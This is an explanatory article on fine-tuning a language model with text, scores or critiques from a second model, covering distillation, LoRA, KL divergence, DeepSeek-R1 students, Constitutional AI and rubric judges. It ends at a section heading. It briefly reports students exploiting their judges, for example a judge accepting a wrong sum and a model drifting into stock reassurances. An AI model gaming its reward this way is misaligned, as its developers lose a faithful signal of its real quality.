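# Fine-Tuning a Generative Model with Outputs from a Second Generative Model

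## What does it mean for one generative model to train another?

A generative model is a computer program that has learned a probability distribution over some kind of data, such as text or images, and produces new examples by sampling from it. Developers usually build one in stages. Pretraining fits the model to a very large, general dataset. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller dataset to adapt the model to a task, a subject or a manner of answering. People used to write most of this smaller dataset. Today a second generative model often writes it, or grades what the first model writes, in large part because this costs less. In *Lecture 7* of his course on this later stage of training, Lambert estimates that a human judgement about which of two answers is better costs from one to more than ten dollars, while a language model's costs less than a cent.

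A language model is a generative model of text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities, as RLHF Book's *Course Prereqs* describes. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product with one factor for each token:

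$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, the numbers that training changes, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before position *t*. A diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until an image remains.

The student, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning papers, is the model whose weights change during training. A teacher is a second model that supplies text, or probabilities for each token, for the student to match. A judge is a second model that reads the student's output and returns a score, a preference between two answers, or a written critique. These terms describe roles, so the same language model can be a teacher for one student and a judge for another, and a teacher can be a copy of the student with a hint in its prompt.

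A school arithmetic problem illustrates the jobs. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. How many did they draw altogether? Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, so the total is 41. A student reasons correctly as far as 5 + 8 + 28 and then writes 31. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports this mistake from a small language model in training, whose judge accepted the answer. Only the last number is wrong, so the answer is a good test of how precisely each kind of feedback locates an error.

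### From examples and rewards to new weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes pairs of a prompt and a finished answer and raises the probability that the student assigns to the answer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise. With the sign turned round, it becomes a loss to minimise:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

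Each token in the example adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the tokens that the student rated unlikely influence training the most. An optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the step on the next batch of examples. The formula does not depend on who wrote *y*, so the loss is computed the same way for a schoolteacher's solution to the pictures problem and a language model's.

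Reinforcement learning needs no finished answers. The student writes several attempts, known as rollouts, each attempt receives a number as its reward, and the training step makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. (Wang's student learned through GRPO, a variant that compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other.)

SFT and reinforcement learning provide very different amounts of information. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* roughly estimates that supervised training provides information in proportion to the number of tokens in an example, while a reward provides about the same small amount per attempt, however long the attempt is. At one bit per attempt, a run over 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each provides 320,000 bits.

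Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each adapted version of a model is as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, leaves each chosen weight matrix *W* fixed, trains two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and adds their product to *W*:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where the rank *r* is small. *B* starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original before the first update. Most implementations also multiply *BA* by a constant. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

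Whether such a small update works as well as full fine-tuning depends on how much the model has to learn. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized SFT datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the thin matrices could hold. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. This fits the estimate above, since a rank-1 LoRA for a model with 8 billion weights still has about 3 million trainable numbers in which to store those 320,000 bits. LoRA's performance also depends on which layers it adapts. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, but the lab got markedly worse results that way than by adapting the feed-forward layers.

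### Two measures of distance from a teacher

A student that is supposed to match a teacher's probabilities needs a measure of how far off it is. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it has two directions. With *T*(*z*) for the teacher's probability of an outcome *z* and *S*(*z*) for the student's, they are:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_z T(z) \ln \frac{T(z)}{S(z)} \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_z S(z) \ln \frac{S(z)}{T(z)}$$

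Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights each difference between the distributions by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a teacher with probabilities 0.48, 0.04 and 0.48, so that two continuations are good and the one in the middle is bad. A broad student assigns one third to each token. A narrow student assigns 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. With natural logarithms, the three tokens contribute as follows:

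| Measure | Student | First token | Second token | Third token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Broad | 0.175 | −0.085 | 0.175 | 0.27 |
| Forward KL | Narrow | −0.302 | 0.028 | 0.860 | 0.59 |
| Reverse KL | Broad | −0.122 | 0.707 | −0.122 | 0.46 |
| Reverse KL | Narrow | 0.566 | −0.014 | −0.143 | 0.41 |

The broad student has the lower forward KL, and the narrow student has the lower reverse KL. Almost all of the narrow student's forward KL comes from the third token, which the teacher produces nearly half the time and the student hardly ever produces. The broad student's reverse KL comes from the second token, which the student produces a third of the time and the teacher almost never produces. Lambert uses the standard labels "mass-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

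The choice between forward and reverse KL matters only when the student cannot copy the teacher exactly, which is normal when the student is small and the teacher is large. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates the difference with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Minimizing forward KL spreads the student over both peaks and the valley between them, while minimizing reverse KL places it near one peak.

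SFT on a teacher's text minimizes the forward KL from teacher to student. When the teacher samples the examples, the average SFT loss equals this forward KL plus the teacher's entropy (a measure of how spread out its distribution is). The entropy does not depend on the student, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the forward KL. In the three-token example, the entropy is 0.83, and the SFT losses of the broad and narrow students are 1.10 and 1.42. Computing the loss does not require the teacher's probabilities, because the sampled text already contains each token as often as the teacher produces it. Reverse KL averages over text from the student instead, and computing it requires the teacher's probabilities for that text.

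Both procedures are called distillation. In the original technical sense, as Lambert notes, the student matches the teacher's full probability distribution. People now commonly use the word for any training of a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, including plain SFT on text from a commercial chatbot.

### Text from the teacher or from the student

Training is on-policy when the text comes from the current student, and off-policy when it comes from any other source, such as a person, a teacher, or an earlier version of the student. Song and Zheng distinguish "off-policy" from "offline", which means training on a fixed collection. An answer that was on-policy when the student wrote it becomes off-policy as training continues, even if a teacher grades it again.

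A competent teacher does not write 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, so its off-policy text contains no example of how to continue after such an error. The student, however, has to continue from its own errors whenever it is in use. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster play, where the moves are excellent but occur in positions that a novice seldom reaches. This problem is called exposure bias, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies it as the weakness of training on fixed teacher text.

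Before anyone distilled language models, researchers on imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's actions, had studied how bad the gap can get. Suppose the learner errs with a small probability ε at each step in situations that the expert would reach. One error can lead it into unfamiliar situations, where it makes more errors. In the worst case, the total error over *T* steps grows in proportion to ε*T*², so doubling the length of an answer can quadruple the total error. If the expert instead labels the situations that the learner actually reaches, the growth falls to ε*T*, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Lambert warns that this is more of an analogy than a theorem for language models, because the losses compare probabilities rather than count right and wrong moves.

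Strictly speaking, the source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence are separate choices, as Song and Zheng treat them, though they are easy to confuse. A developer who has the teacher's whole distribution at a given point in the student's answer can compute either direction there. Lambert's slides pair on-policy training with reverse KL, which is natural for the simplest method because a token sampled from the student directly gives an estimate of reverse KL.

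### What the second model supplies

The student's developer can get four kinds of material from a second model. The table shows what each would contain for the pictures problem, assuming the second model is good at arithmetic.

| Signal | Content for the answer 31 | Access to the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Example text | A complete solution that ends in 41, with no mention of 31 | Text only |
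| Score or critique | A low mark for the whole answer, or the remark that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41 | Text only |
| Token probabilities on the student's output | High values up to the last equals sign, then a low value where 31 begins | Probabilities |
| Weight change | A matrix *BA* for arithmetic word problems in general | Weights |

Example text requires the least access to the teacher model, since anyone who can send a prompt to a model can collect its answers. Even so, the text returned can be incomplete. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a student model would learn most from that reasoning. According to Lambert, the closed commercial services stopped returning it, which pushed developers towards open models as teachers.

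A developer can also get scores through text alone, provided that the judge will read the student's answer and reply with a mark. But the developer may want a finer scale than yes or no. Wang asked the judge whether the final answer was correct and built the reward from the gap between the judge's internal scores for the words "Yes" and "No", which requires access to those internal scores. A single score covers the whole answer, so a zero for 31 counts equally against the correct steps before it. A critique can identify the faulty sum, but the developer must then find a way to turn the critique into a training signal.

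To provide token probabilities, the teacher has to evaluate text that it did not write. The simplest version uses one number per position, the probability the teacher assigns to the token the student chose. That number can mark the 3 in 31 as a mistake without revealing that it should have been a 4. The teacher's full distribution at that position reveals both, and this is what Song and Zheng mean by "white-box access". The teacher and student also have to split text into tokens in the same way, or their probabilities refer to different tokens. Lambert thinks this requirement is part of the reason the method thrives within a single developer's family of models.

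Weight changes come from a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. In *Zhyper* (Abdalla, Frey and colleagues, 2025), a user describes a task in words, and the hypernetwork turns the description into a LoRA update for a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The hypernetwork is a generative model in a looser sense than the others, because it outputs numbers that only one particular student can use. It also requires the most access. *Zhyper* trains the hypernetwork by running the SFT loss through the student, which requires the weights of both. The finished update depends on the task description and would be the same whether the student had written 31 or 41.

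## How does a model learn from text that another model wrote?

To train a student on a teacher's text, a developer chooses prompts, has the teacher answer them, throws away the answers that fail a check, and runs SFT on the rest. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in 2025 to train a family of smaller reasoning models on text from its large one, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives enough detail to follow the data from start to finish.

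DeepSeek gathered problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a partly trained version of R1 answered each one several times. When a fixed rule could check an answer, such as by comparing the final number with a known answer, a program marked it. For other problems, DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3 compared the new answer with a reference answer and labelled it "correct" or "incorrect". DeepSeek kept the correct answers, except those whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

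DeepSeek kept about 600,000 worked solutions and added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks. The full dataset averaged 5,355 tokens per example, or roughly 4.3 billion in total. DeepSeek used SFT alone to train the students, which were open models from the Qwen and Llama families with 1.5 to 70 billion weights.

On the pictures problem, this kind of rule keeps the solutions that end in 41 and discards those that end in 31. It also keeps a solution that reaches 41 through two mistakes that cancel out, because it checks only the final answer.

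### Which steps of the pipeline matter

Developers long chose their prompts and filters by intuition, because testing each choice means generating a new dataset and training a new student. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 such tests, changing one step of the pipeline at a time. For each test, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model on it, and averaged the student's scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science.

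The choice of questions strongly affected the student's average score, which differed by 17.2 points between the best and worst sources of programming questions. Questions written by people did no better as a group than questions written by a language model. Mixing in more sources lowered the average score, from 41.3 with the two best programming sources to 36.4 with sixteen. Selecting hard questions also helped. The team had a language model rate the difficulty of each programming question, and for mathematics and science the team kept the questions that a model answered at greatest length. In mathematics and code, the best of these filters beat random selection by 4 to 6 points.

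Training on sixteen of the teacher model's answers to each question worked about as well as training on one answer each to sixteen times as many questions. This matters in practice because good questions are in shorter supply than the teacher's answers.

Surprisingly, Guha and colleagues found that no method of filtering answers clearly beat training on everything in any of the three subjects. For mathematics, they generated twice as many answers as they needed and cut the set in half in various ways. A random half gave an average score of 41.6, while a half that a GPT model had verified gave 40.0. The team left filtering out of its final recipe, but most others have kept it. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, the datasets typically contain validated reasoning.

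Wrong answers may do little damage because a long solution with a wrong ending can still contain thousands of tokens of sound reasoning. Verification also tilts the dataset towards problems that the teacher solves most often, since a problem solved in fifteen of sixteen attempts contributes fifteen examples and a problem solved once contributes only one. The filtering experiments did not test either explanation directly. Their teacher was R1, which is usually right, and a checker has more to remove when the teacher is weak.

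### What a sample conveys about the teacher

Kim and Rush worked out the reasoning behind this kind of training for machine translation, years before chatbots. A translation model produces a sentence word by word, and earlier distillation methods matched the teacher's probabilities for one word at a time. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, asked the student to match the teacher's probabilities for entire sentences:

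$$L_{\text{seq}}(\theta) = -\sum_{y} T(y \mid x)\,\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here *T*(*y* | *x*) is the teacher's probability of the complete output *y*. The sum runs over every possible output, so nobody can compute it exactly. The average SFT loss on outputs sampled from the teacher estimates the sum, and lowering that loss lowers the forward KL, as described earlier.

Kim and Rush took a cruder shortcut and trained the student on one highly probable translation of each source sentence. They found it with beam search, a procedure that keeps the few best partial sentences at each word. For German to English, this translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability, but the method still worked. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. It scored 4.2 points higher than a model trained without distillation on BLEU, a standard measure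 of overlap with human translations, when both models picked the most probable word at each step.

Text without probabilities is a noisier signal. In the earlier three-token example, the teacher's probabilities were 0.48, 0.04 and 0.48, and a broad student gave one third to each token. An SFT step pushes each token's score in proportion to the target minus the student's probability:

| Target | First token | Second token | Third token |
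|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's full distribution | +0.15 | −0.29 | +0.15 |
| Sampled text that contains the first token | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Training on the sampled text lowers the third token's probability, although the teacher gives it the same probability as the first. Over many samples from the same position, these errors cancel out and the average matches the first row of the table. But a reasoning answer thousands of tokens long is practically unique, so at most positions the student trains on only one of the continuations the teacher might have written. It has to make up for the missing ones by averaging over similar positions in other examples.

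Kim and Rush write that the teacher's full probabilities give the student information about alternative words and make its updates less noisy. But in their tests, training on whole sentences written by the teacher worked better for English to German than training on human translations with the teacher's probabilities for each word. The two methods worked about equally well for Thai to English. A developer who has both the teacher's sentences and its probabilities can combine them.

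A filter on the answers changes what the student is matching. Suppose *c*(*x*, *y*) is 1 for an answer that passes the check and 0 otherwise. The kept answers follow this distribution:

$$T_{\text{kept}}(y \mid x) = \frac{T(y \mid x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} T(y' \mid x)\,c(x,y')}$$

Suppose a teacher solves a problem on 60% of its attempts. If a checker removes the incorrect solutions without making mistakes, the student trains only on correct ones and can in principle become more reliable on that problem than the teacher. However, filtering does not reduce exposure bias, because all the text still comes from the teacher.

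### Style and competence

In 2023, several groups began applying sequence-level distillation to chatbots by fine-tuning smaller open models on text from OpenAI's models. Stanford's Alpaca was an early example. The Vicuna team claimed that its model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon lose their advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA on just under 90,000 publicly available ChatGPT conversations and answers. The fine-tuned models looked excellent at first. In blind comparisons, paid raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends.

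Tests with definite answers gave different results. The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA models on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions about the subjects of Wikipedia articles. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training text from ChatGPT | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | LLaMA, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 generated questions and answers in the benchmark's style | 22 | 27 |

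Training on the broad conversations made both models less accurate on facts but much more like ChatGPT in style. Before training, LLaMA produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT had produced one. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% agreement between two separate ChatGPT answers. Raters without expert knowledge or much time saw confident, well-organised answers and missed the errors in them.

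Gudibande and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. If the teacher's answers contain facts that the student never learned, the student may even learn to guess. The researchers recommended working on better base models, since a larger LLaMA improved the results far more than additional imitation data did. Their finding was about broad imitation; on one narrow kind of question, 6,000 examples closed much of the gap, as the bottom row of the table shows.

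The R1 students showed that text can transfer much more than style, at least in mathematics. AIME 2024 is a mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, and each answer is a whole number, so a confident tone earns nothing. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench of programming problems. These are the percentages that DeepSeek reported:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
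|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, 7 billion weights | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but far below it on science and programming. This unevenness fits what Gudibande and colleagues found about narrow imitation, since almost half of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics and DeepSeek categorized only about 10,000 as science and engineering questions.

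The two results can be reconciled because DeepSeek's students started from better base models, trained on tens of times more tokens, and were given the teacher's reasoning as well as its conclusions. Since the studies differ in all three ways, comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed. The reasoning was probably important, because a model can apply a method for checking its arithmetic to new problems, unlike a fact about one film.

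### How much text it takes

The OpenThoughts experiments produced OpenThoughts3, a dataset of 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. Each question appears with sixteen answers, so the dataset has at most 75,000 different questions. Guha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student model on the full set. It scored 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025, which they had held back while designing the recipe.

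Thinking Machines Lab used the same dataset to train a different student, the base version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights. After 400,000 prompts (which must include repeats of the same question) it reached 60% on AIME 2024. Past the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the score rose log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the data added about the same number of points. The lab extended this line and estimated that 70% would take about 2 million prompts. A line through those two points is

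$$\text{score}(n) \approx 60 + 10\,\frac{\ln(n / 400{,}000)}{\ln 5}$$

and gives about 4.3 points per doubling. The first 4.3 points above 60% would cost another 400,000 prompts, and the next 4.3 would cost 800,000.

The lab acknowledges that the line is an extrapolation above 400,000 prompts. For 1.2 million examples, the formula gives about 67%, close to the 69.0% that Guha and colleagues measured on a different student. The slope also holds only for full fine-tuning on this dataset. LoRA at rank 32 trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after the same training. More data also may not make up for a poorer recipe. In Guha and colleagues' comparison, 1.4 million examples from another public dataset took their starting model to only 28.3%.

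Because of these diminishing returns, developers now often use SFT on a teacher's text as a first stage. Thinking Machines Lab ran it before all its experiments with on-policy methods, and the Qwen team did something similar before applying reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation to Qwen3. Going first helps because SFT can raise the probability of a token that appears in the teacher's text even if the student almost never produces it, while a method that grades the student's own text can do so only after the student writes that token.

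The student does not have to be smaller than the teacher either. Since June 2026, the lab's published recipes have used Qwen3.5-9B, a fine-tuned model, as the teacher for its own base model. Repeating this process over many generations risks model collapse, in which the models lose diversity and accuracy.

### Why the strongest teacher may not be the best

Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, was a better teacher than R1, a much larger model that had outscored it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian entrance examination. A student trained on QwQ-32B's mathematics answers averaged 71.6 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.8 for one trained on R1's. Small size alone does not explain the benefit, because a third teacher, the 14-billion-weight Phi-4-reasoning-plus, did much worse than either.

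Perhaps a Qwen student can continue QwQ-32B's text more easily because the two models come from the same family. The experiment included only one student, so it cannot show whether this explanation is right. The results do support trying several teachers on a small dataset before generating a million answers with one of them.

A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student when both belong to the same family. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured it by training students from scratch on the predictions of teachers of many sizes. They fitted a formula for the student's loss:

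$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

- $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the losses of the student and the teacher, measured as the average negative log-probability per token on ordinary text that neither has trained on.
- $N_S$ is the number of weights in the student, leaving out those that represent its vocabulary, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens on which it learns from the teacher.
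- $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss that the same student would reach by ordinary training on $D_S$ tokens.
- The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or trains on more tokens, so a student with unlimited capacity and data would match the teacher's loss. The factors in front of it measure how hard the teacher is to imitate, and they grow as $L_T$ falls. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the second, and beyond some point the second rises by more than the first falls. The behaviour changes where the ratio of the teacher's loss to the loss the student could reach alone equals the constant $d_1$. The formula doesn't include the teacher's size or training data because, in these experiments, they affected the student only through $L_T$.

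The formula matched the results to within about 1%, including runs with stronger models than those used to fit it. Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training catches up with distillation once the student has enough data or computing power, so distillation mainly helps when these are limited and a teacher already exists.

The law offers qualitative guidance for the pipeline in this section, but not numerical predictions. Busbridge and colleagues studied pretraining on English web text, using a single family of models with up to 12.6 billion weights, and gave each student the teacher's full probabilities. Fine-tuning an already trained model on sampled solutions differs from that setup in nearly every respect. The law also predicts average loss on web text, not the number of contest problems a student can solve.

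### Permission to train on a model's output

A provider may forbid developers to train other models on its model's text. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude in order to improve their own models. That is twenty times the number of examples used to train the R1 students. Anthropic called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" that developers of leading models routinely apply to their own models, but objected that these campaigns broke its terms of service and regional access restrictions. Fortune (2026) described the allegation as a violation of "corporate law", although the statement it quoted mentions only the terms and the restrictions. None of the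 three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report. Terms of service are also hard to enforce against text that has already spread. Gudibande and colleagues, for example, built their broad ChatGPT dataset from conversations that users had posted online, without sending any prompts to OpenAI's service.

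## How does a model learn from another model's scores and critiques?

A judge model can train a student model by evaluating the student's answers instead of writing answers for it to copy. The approach grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the student to write answers that the preference model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this pipeline but has a language model make the comparisons.

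### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name RLAIF. The team at Anthropic wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without using human labels of harmful answers. Instead of labels, they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. They started from a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it complied with most harmful requests.

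The first stage produces text for SFT. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. In the team's example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then receives an instruction, based on a randomly chosen principle, to explain what is wrong with its answer, and it writes that hacking invades privacy and may be illegal. When instructed to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. The training example pairs the user's question with the rewrite and omits the original answer and the critique.

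The team ran four rounds of critique and rewriting for each of 182,831 prompts, about three quarters of which a language model had written. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites, along with ordinary helpful answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and with large models, asking for a rewrite without a critique worked about as well. The team kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

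The second stage was reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model generated two answers to each prompt. A judge was given the conversation, one of the principles, and the two answers, labeled (A) and (B). The team rescaled the judge's probabilities for the two labels to add up to one. They trained a preference model on these comparisons and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its score as the fine-tuned model's reward.

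Using probabilities instead of plain verdicts made a large difference, and the arithmetic suggests why. A preference model typically turns its scores for two answers, $r_A$ and $r_B$, into a predicted choice with the softmax function:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If the judge gives A a 60% chance of being better, training pulls the gap between the scores towards ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. At 99% the target gap is 4.6, and a plain verdict for A counts as 100%, so training keeps widening the gap without limit. When the team had the judge reason step by step before choosing, the reasoning usually contained the verdict already, which pushed the label probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The student then learned to give extreme responses. The team got better results by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at 0.41.

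Crowdworkers found the finished model less harmful than the team's models trained with human feedback, and it hardly ever gave evasive answers. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that part of this advantage arose because they told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older human labels behind the RLHF model had probably rewarded evasion. Too much training also made the student harsh or prone to stock reassurances, an early case of a student exploiting its judge.

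### AI preferences and human preferences

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested whether AI preferences are as good as human ones when everything else is equal, which Constitutional AI had not done. They trained two copies of a small model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, with the same pipeline, one on human preferences and the other on preferences from the much larger PaLM 2 Large.

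Human raters preferred the AI-trained student's summaries 71% of the time over those of the SFT model it started from, compared with 73% for the student trained on human preferences. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Raters judged 88% of the AI-trained student's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained student. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

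The judge did not need to be larger than the student. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, raters preferred the trained summariser to the SFT model 68% of the time. However, the main comparisons did not include a student fine-tuned on PaLM 2 Large's summaries, so a developer who has a strong model cannot tell from them whether to use it as a judge or as a teacher.

AI feedback has since become the default, according to Lambert, though it has not fully replaced human preferences. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but can build the same bias into the whole dataset. Later studies got the best results by sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. Leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic still uses a constitution, but its training methods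 have changed substantially since 2022.

### Reward models and generative judges

The preference model in Constitutional AI is a classifier-style reward model. Developers usually build this kind of model from a language model by replacing the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a layer that produces a single number. The reward model is fast, but it produces scores without explanations, and developers have to retrain it to change its scoring standards.

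A reward model can also go stale, because it learns from answers the student wrote at the start of training, and the student's later answers look less and less like those. Lee and colleagues avoided this by asking an ordinary language model to score each answer during reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the resulting summaries over those of a student whose reward model had learned from a judge of the same size 60% of the time.

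A generative judge reads its instructions, the prompt and the answer, then writes out its reasoning and then its verdict. Developers can change its standards by editing the instructions. Reasoning first tends to improve the verdict. It brought the AI labels closer to human preferences in Lee and colleagues' tests, and it made the larger models in Bai and colleagues' tests much more accurate at picking the better of two answers. However, the judge has to generate this extra text for every rollout.

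Lambert says that developers rarely need a specialised judge, because the leading general models have already been trained extensively to judge. Smaller models are less dependable, since they often struggle with long scoring instructions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes how to train a smaller model as a judge. Several stronger models score each sample answer on every criterion, and the median becomes the reference score. The judge is rewarded for matching the reference scores and for formatting its output correctly. The reward does not depend on the judge's written reasoning, so this training does not ensure that the reasoning explains the verdict.

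### Single scores, comparisons and rubrics

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time. If it simply writes a whole number from 1 to 10, many answers end up tied. Lee and colleagues got a finer scale by using the expected score, which weights each possible score by the judge's probability of writing it:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

Suppose the judge gives one answer a 30% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 20% of an 8. The expected score is 6.9. For another answer, the chances are 10%, 50% and 40%, which gives 7.3. The most probable score is 7 in both cases, so the difference would be lost if the judge wrote only that number. The expected score is less useful when the judge reasons first, because the reasoning often determines the score before the judge writes it. A developer can instead average the scores from several separate passages of reasoning.

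A pairwise judge chooses the better of two answers, so it does not have to apply a scale consistently. But its choice does not show how much better the winner is, and the number of comparisons grows quickly, with sixteen answers making 120 pairs. Language models, especially small ones, can also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues countered this by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results, which would require 240 comparisons for sixteen answers.

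A rubric is a list of criteria, and since late 2024 developers have increasingly used a separate one for each prompt. Lambert's example is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and gives credit for clear and engaging writing. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no single correct answer but have features a judge can check one by one. A language model usually writes the rubric too, sometimes with negative weights for common mistakes.

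*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses rubrics to train a model that researches a question and writes a report. The judge scores the report from 0 to 4 on each criterion *r*, and dividing by 4 gives a value $s_r$ between 0 and 1. The rubric reward is the average, weighted by each criterion's importance $w_r$:

$$R_{\text{rubric}}(y) = \frac{\sum_r w_r \, s_r(y)}{\sum_r w_r}$$

With weights of 5, 3 and 1 and scores of 4, 2 and 0, the reward is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 9, or 0.72. The rubric makes up half of the total reward. The other half covers format, citations and the use of search tools.

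A model-written rubric may omit things that an expert would look for. *Rubricon* (2026) tested automatically written rubrics by training Qwen3.5-9B with them on 1,204 health questions, then scoring its answers to 500 others against expert-written rubrics. Of the two automatic methods compared, *Rubricon*'s own did better. However, the same small Gemini model applied the rubrics in both training and testing, so Qwen could have raised its scores in both by learning what that model tends to score highly.

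Whether more detailed feedback is worth collecting depends on its purpose. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, measured how well different kinds of human feedback predict which answer annotators prefer overall. Choices between two answers provided most of the predictive information, and scores and written comments added little, partly because the thing being predicted was itself a preference. The survey recommends richer feedback for narrower purposes, such as finding the step where an argument goes wrong.

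### How GRPO turns scores into an update

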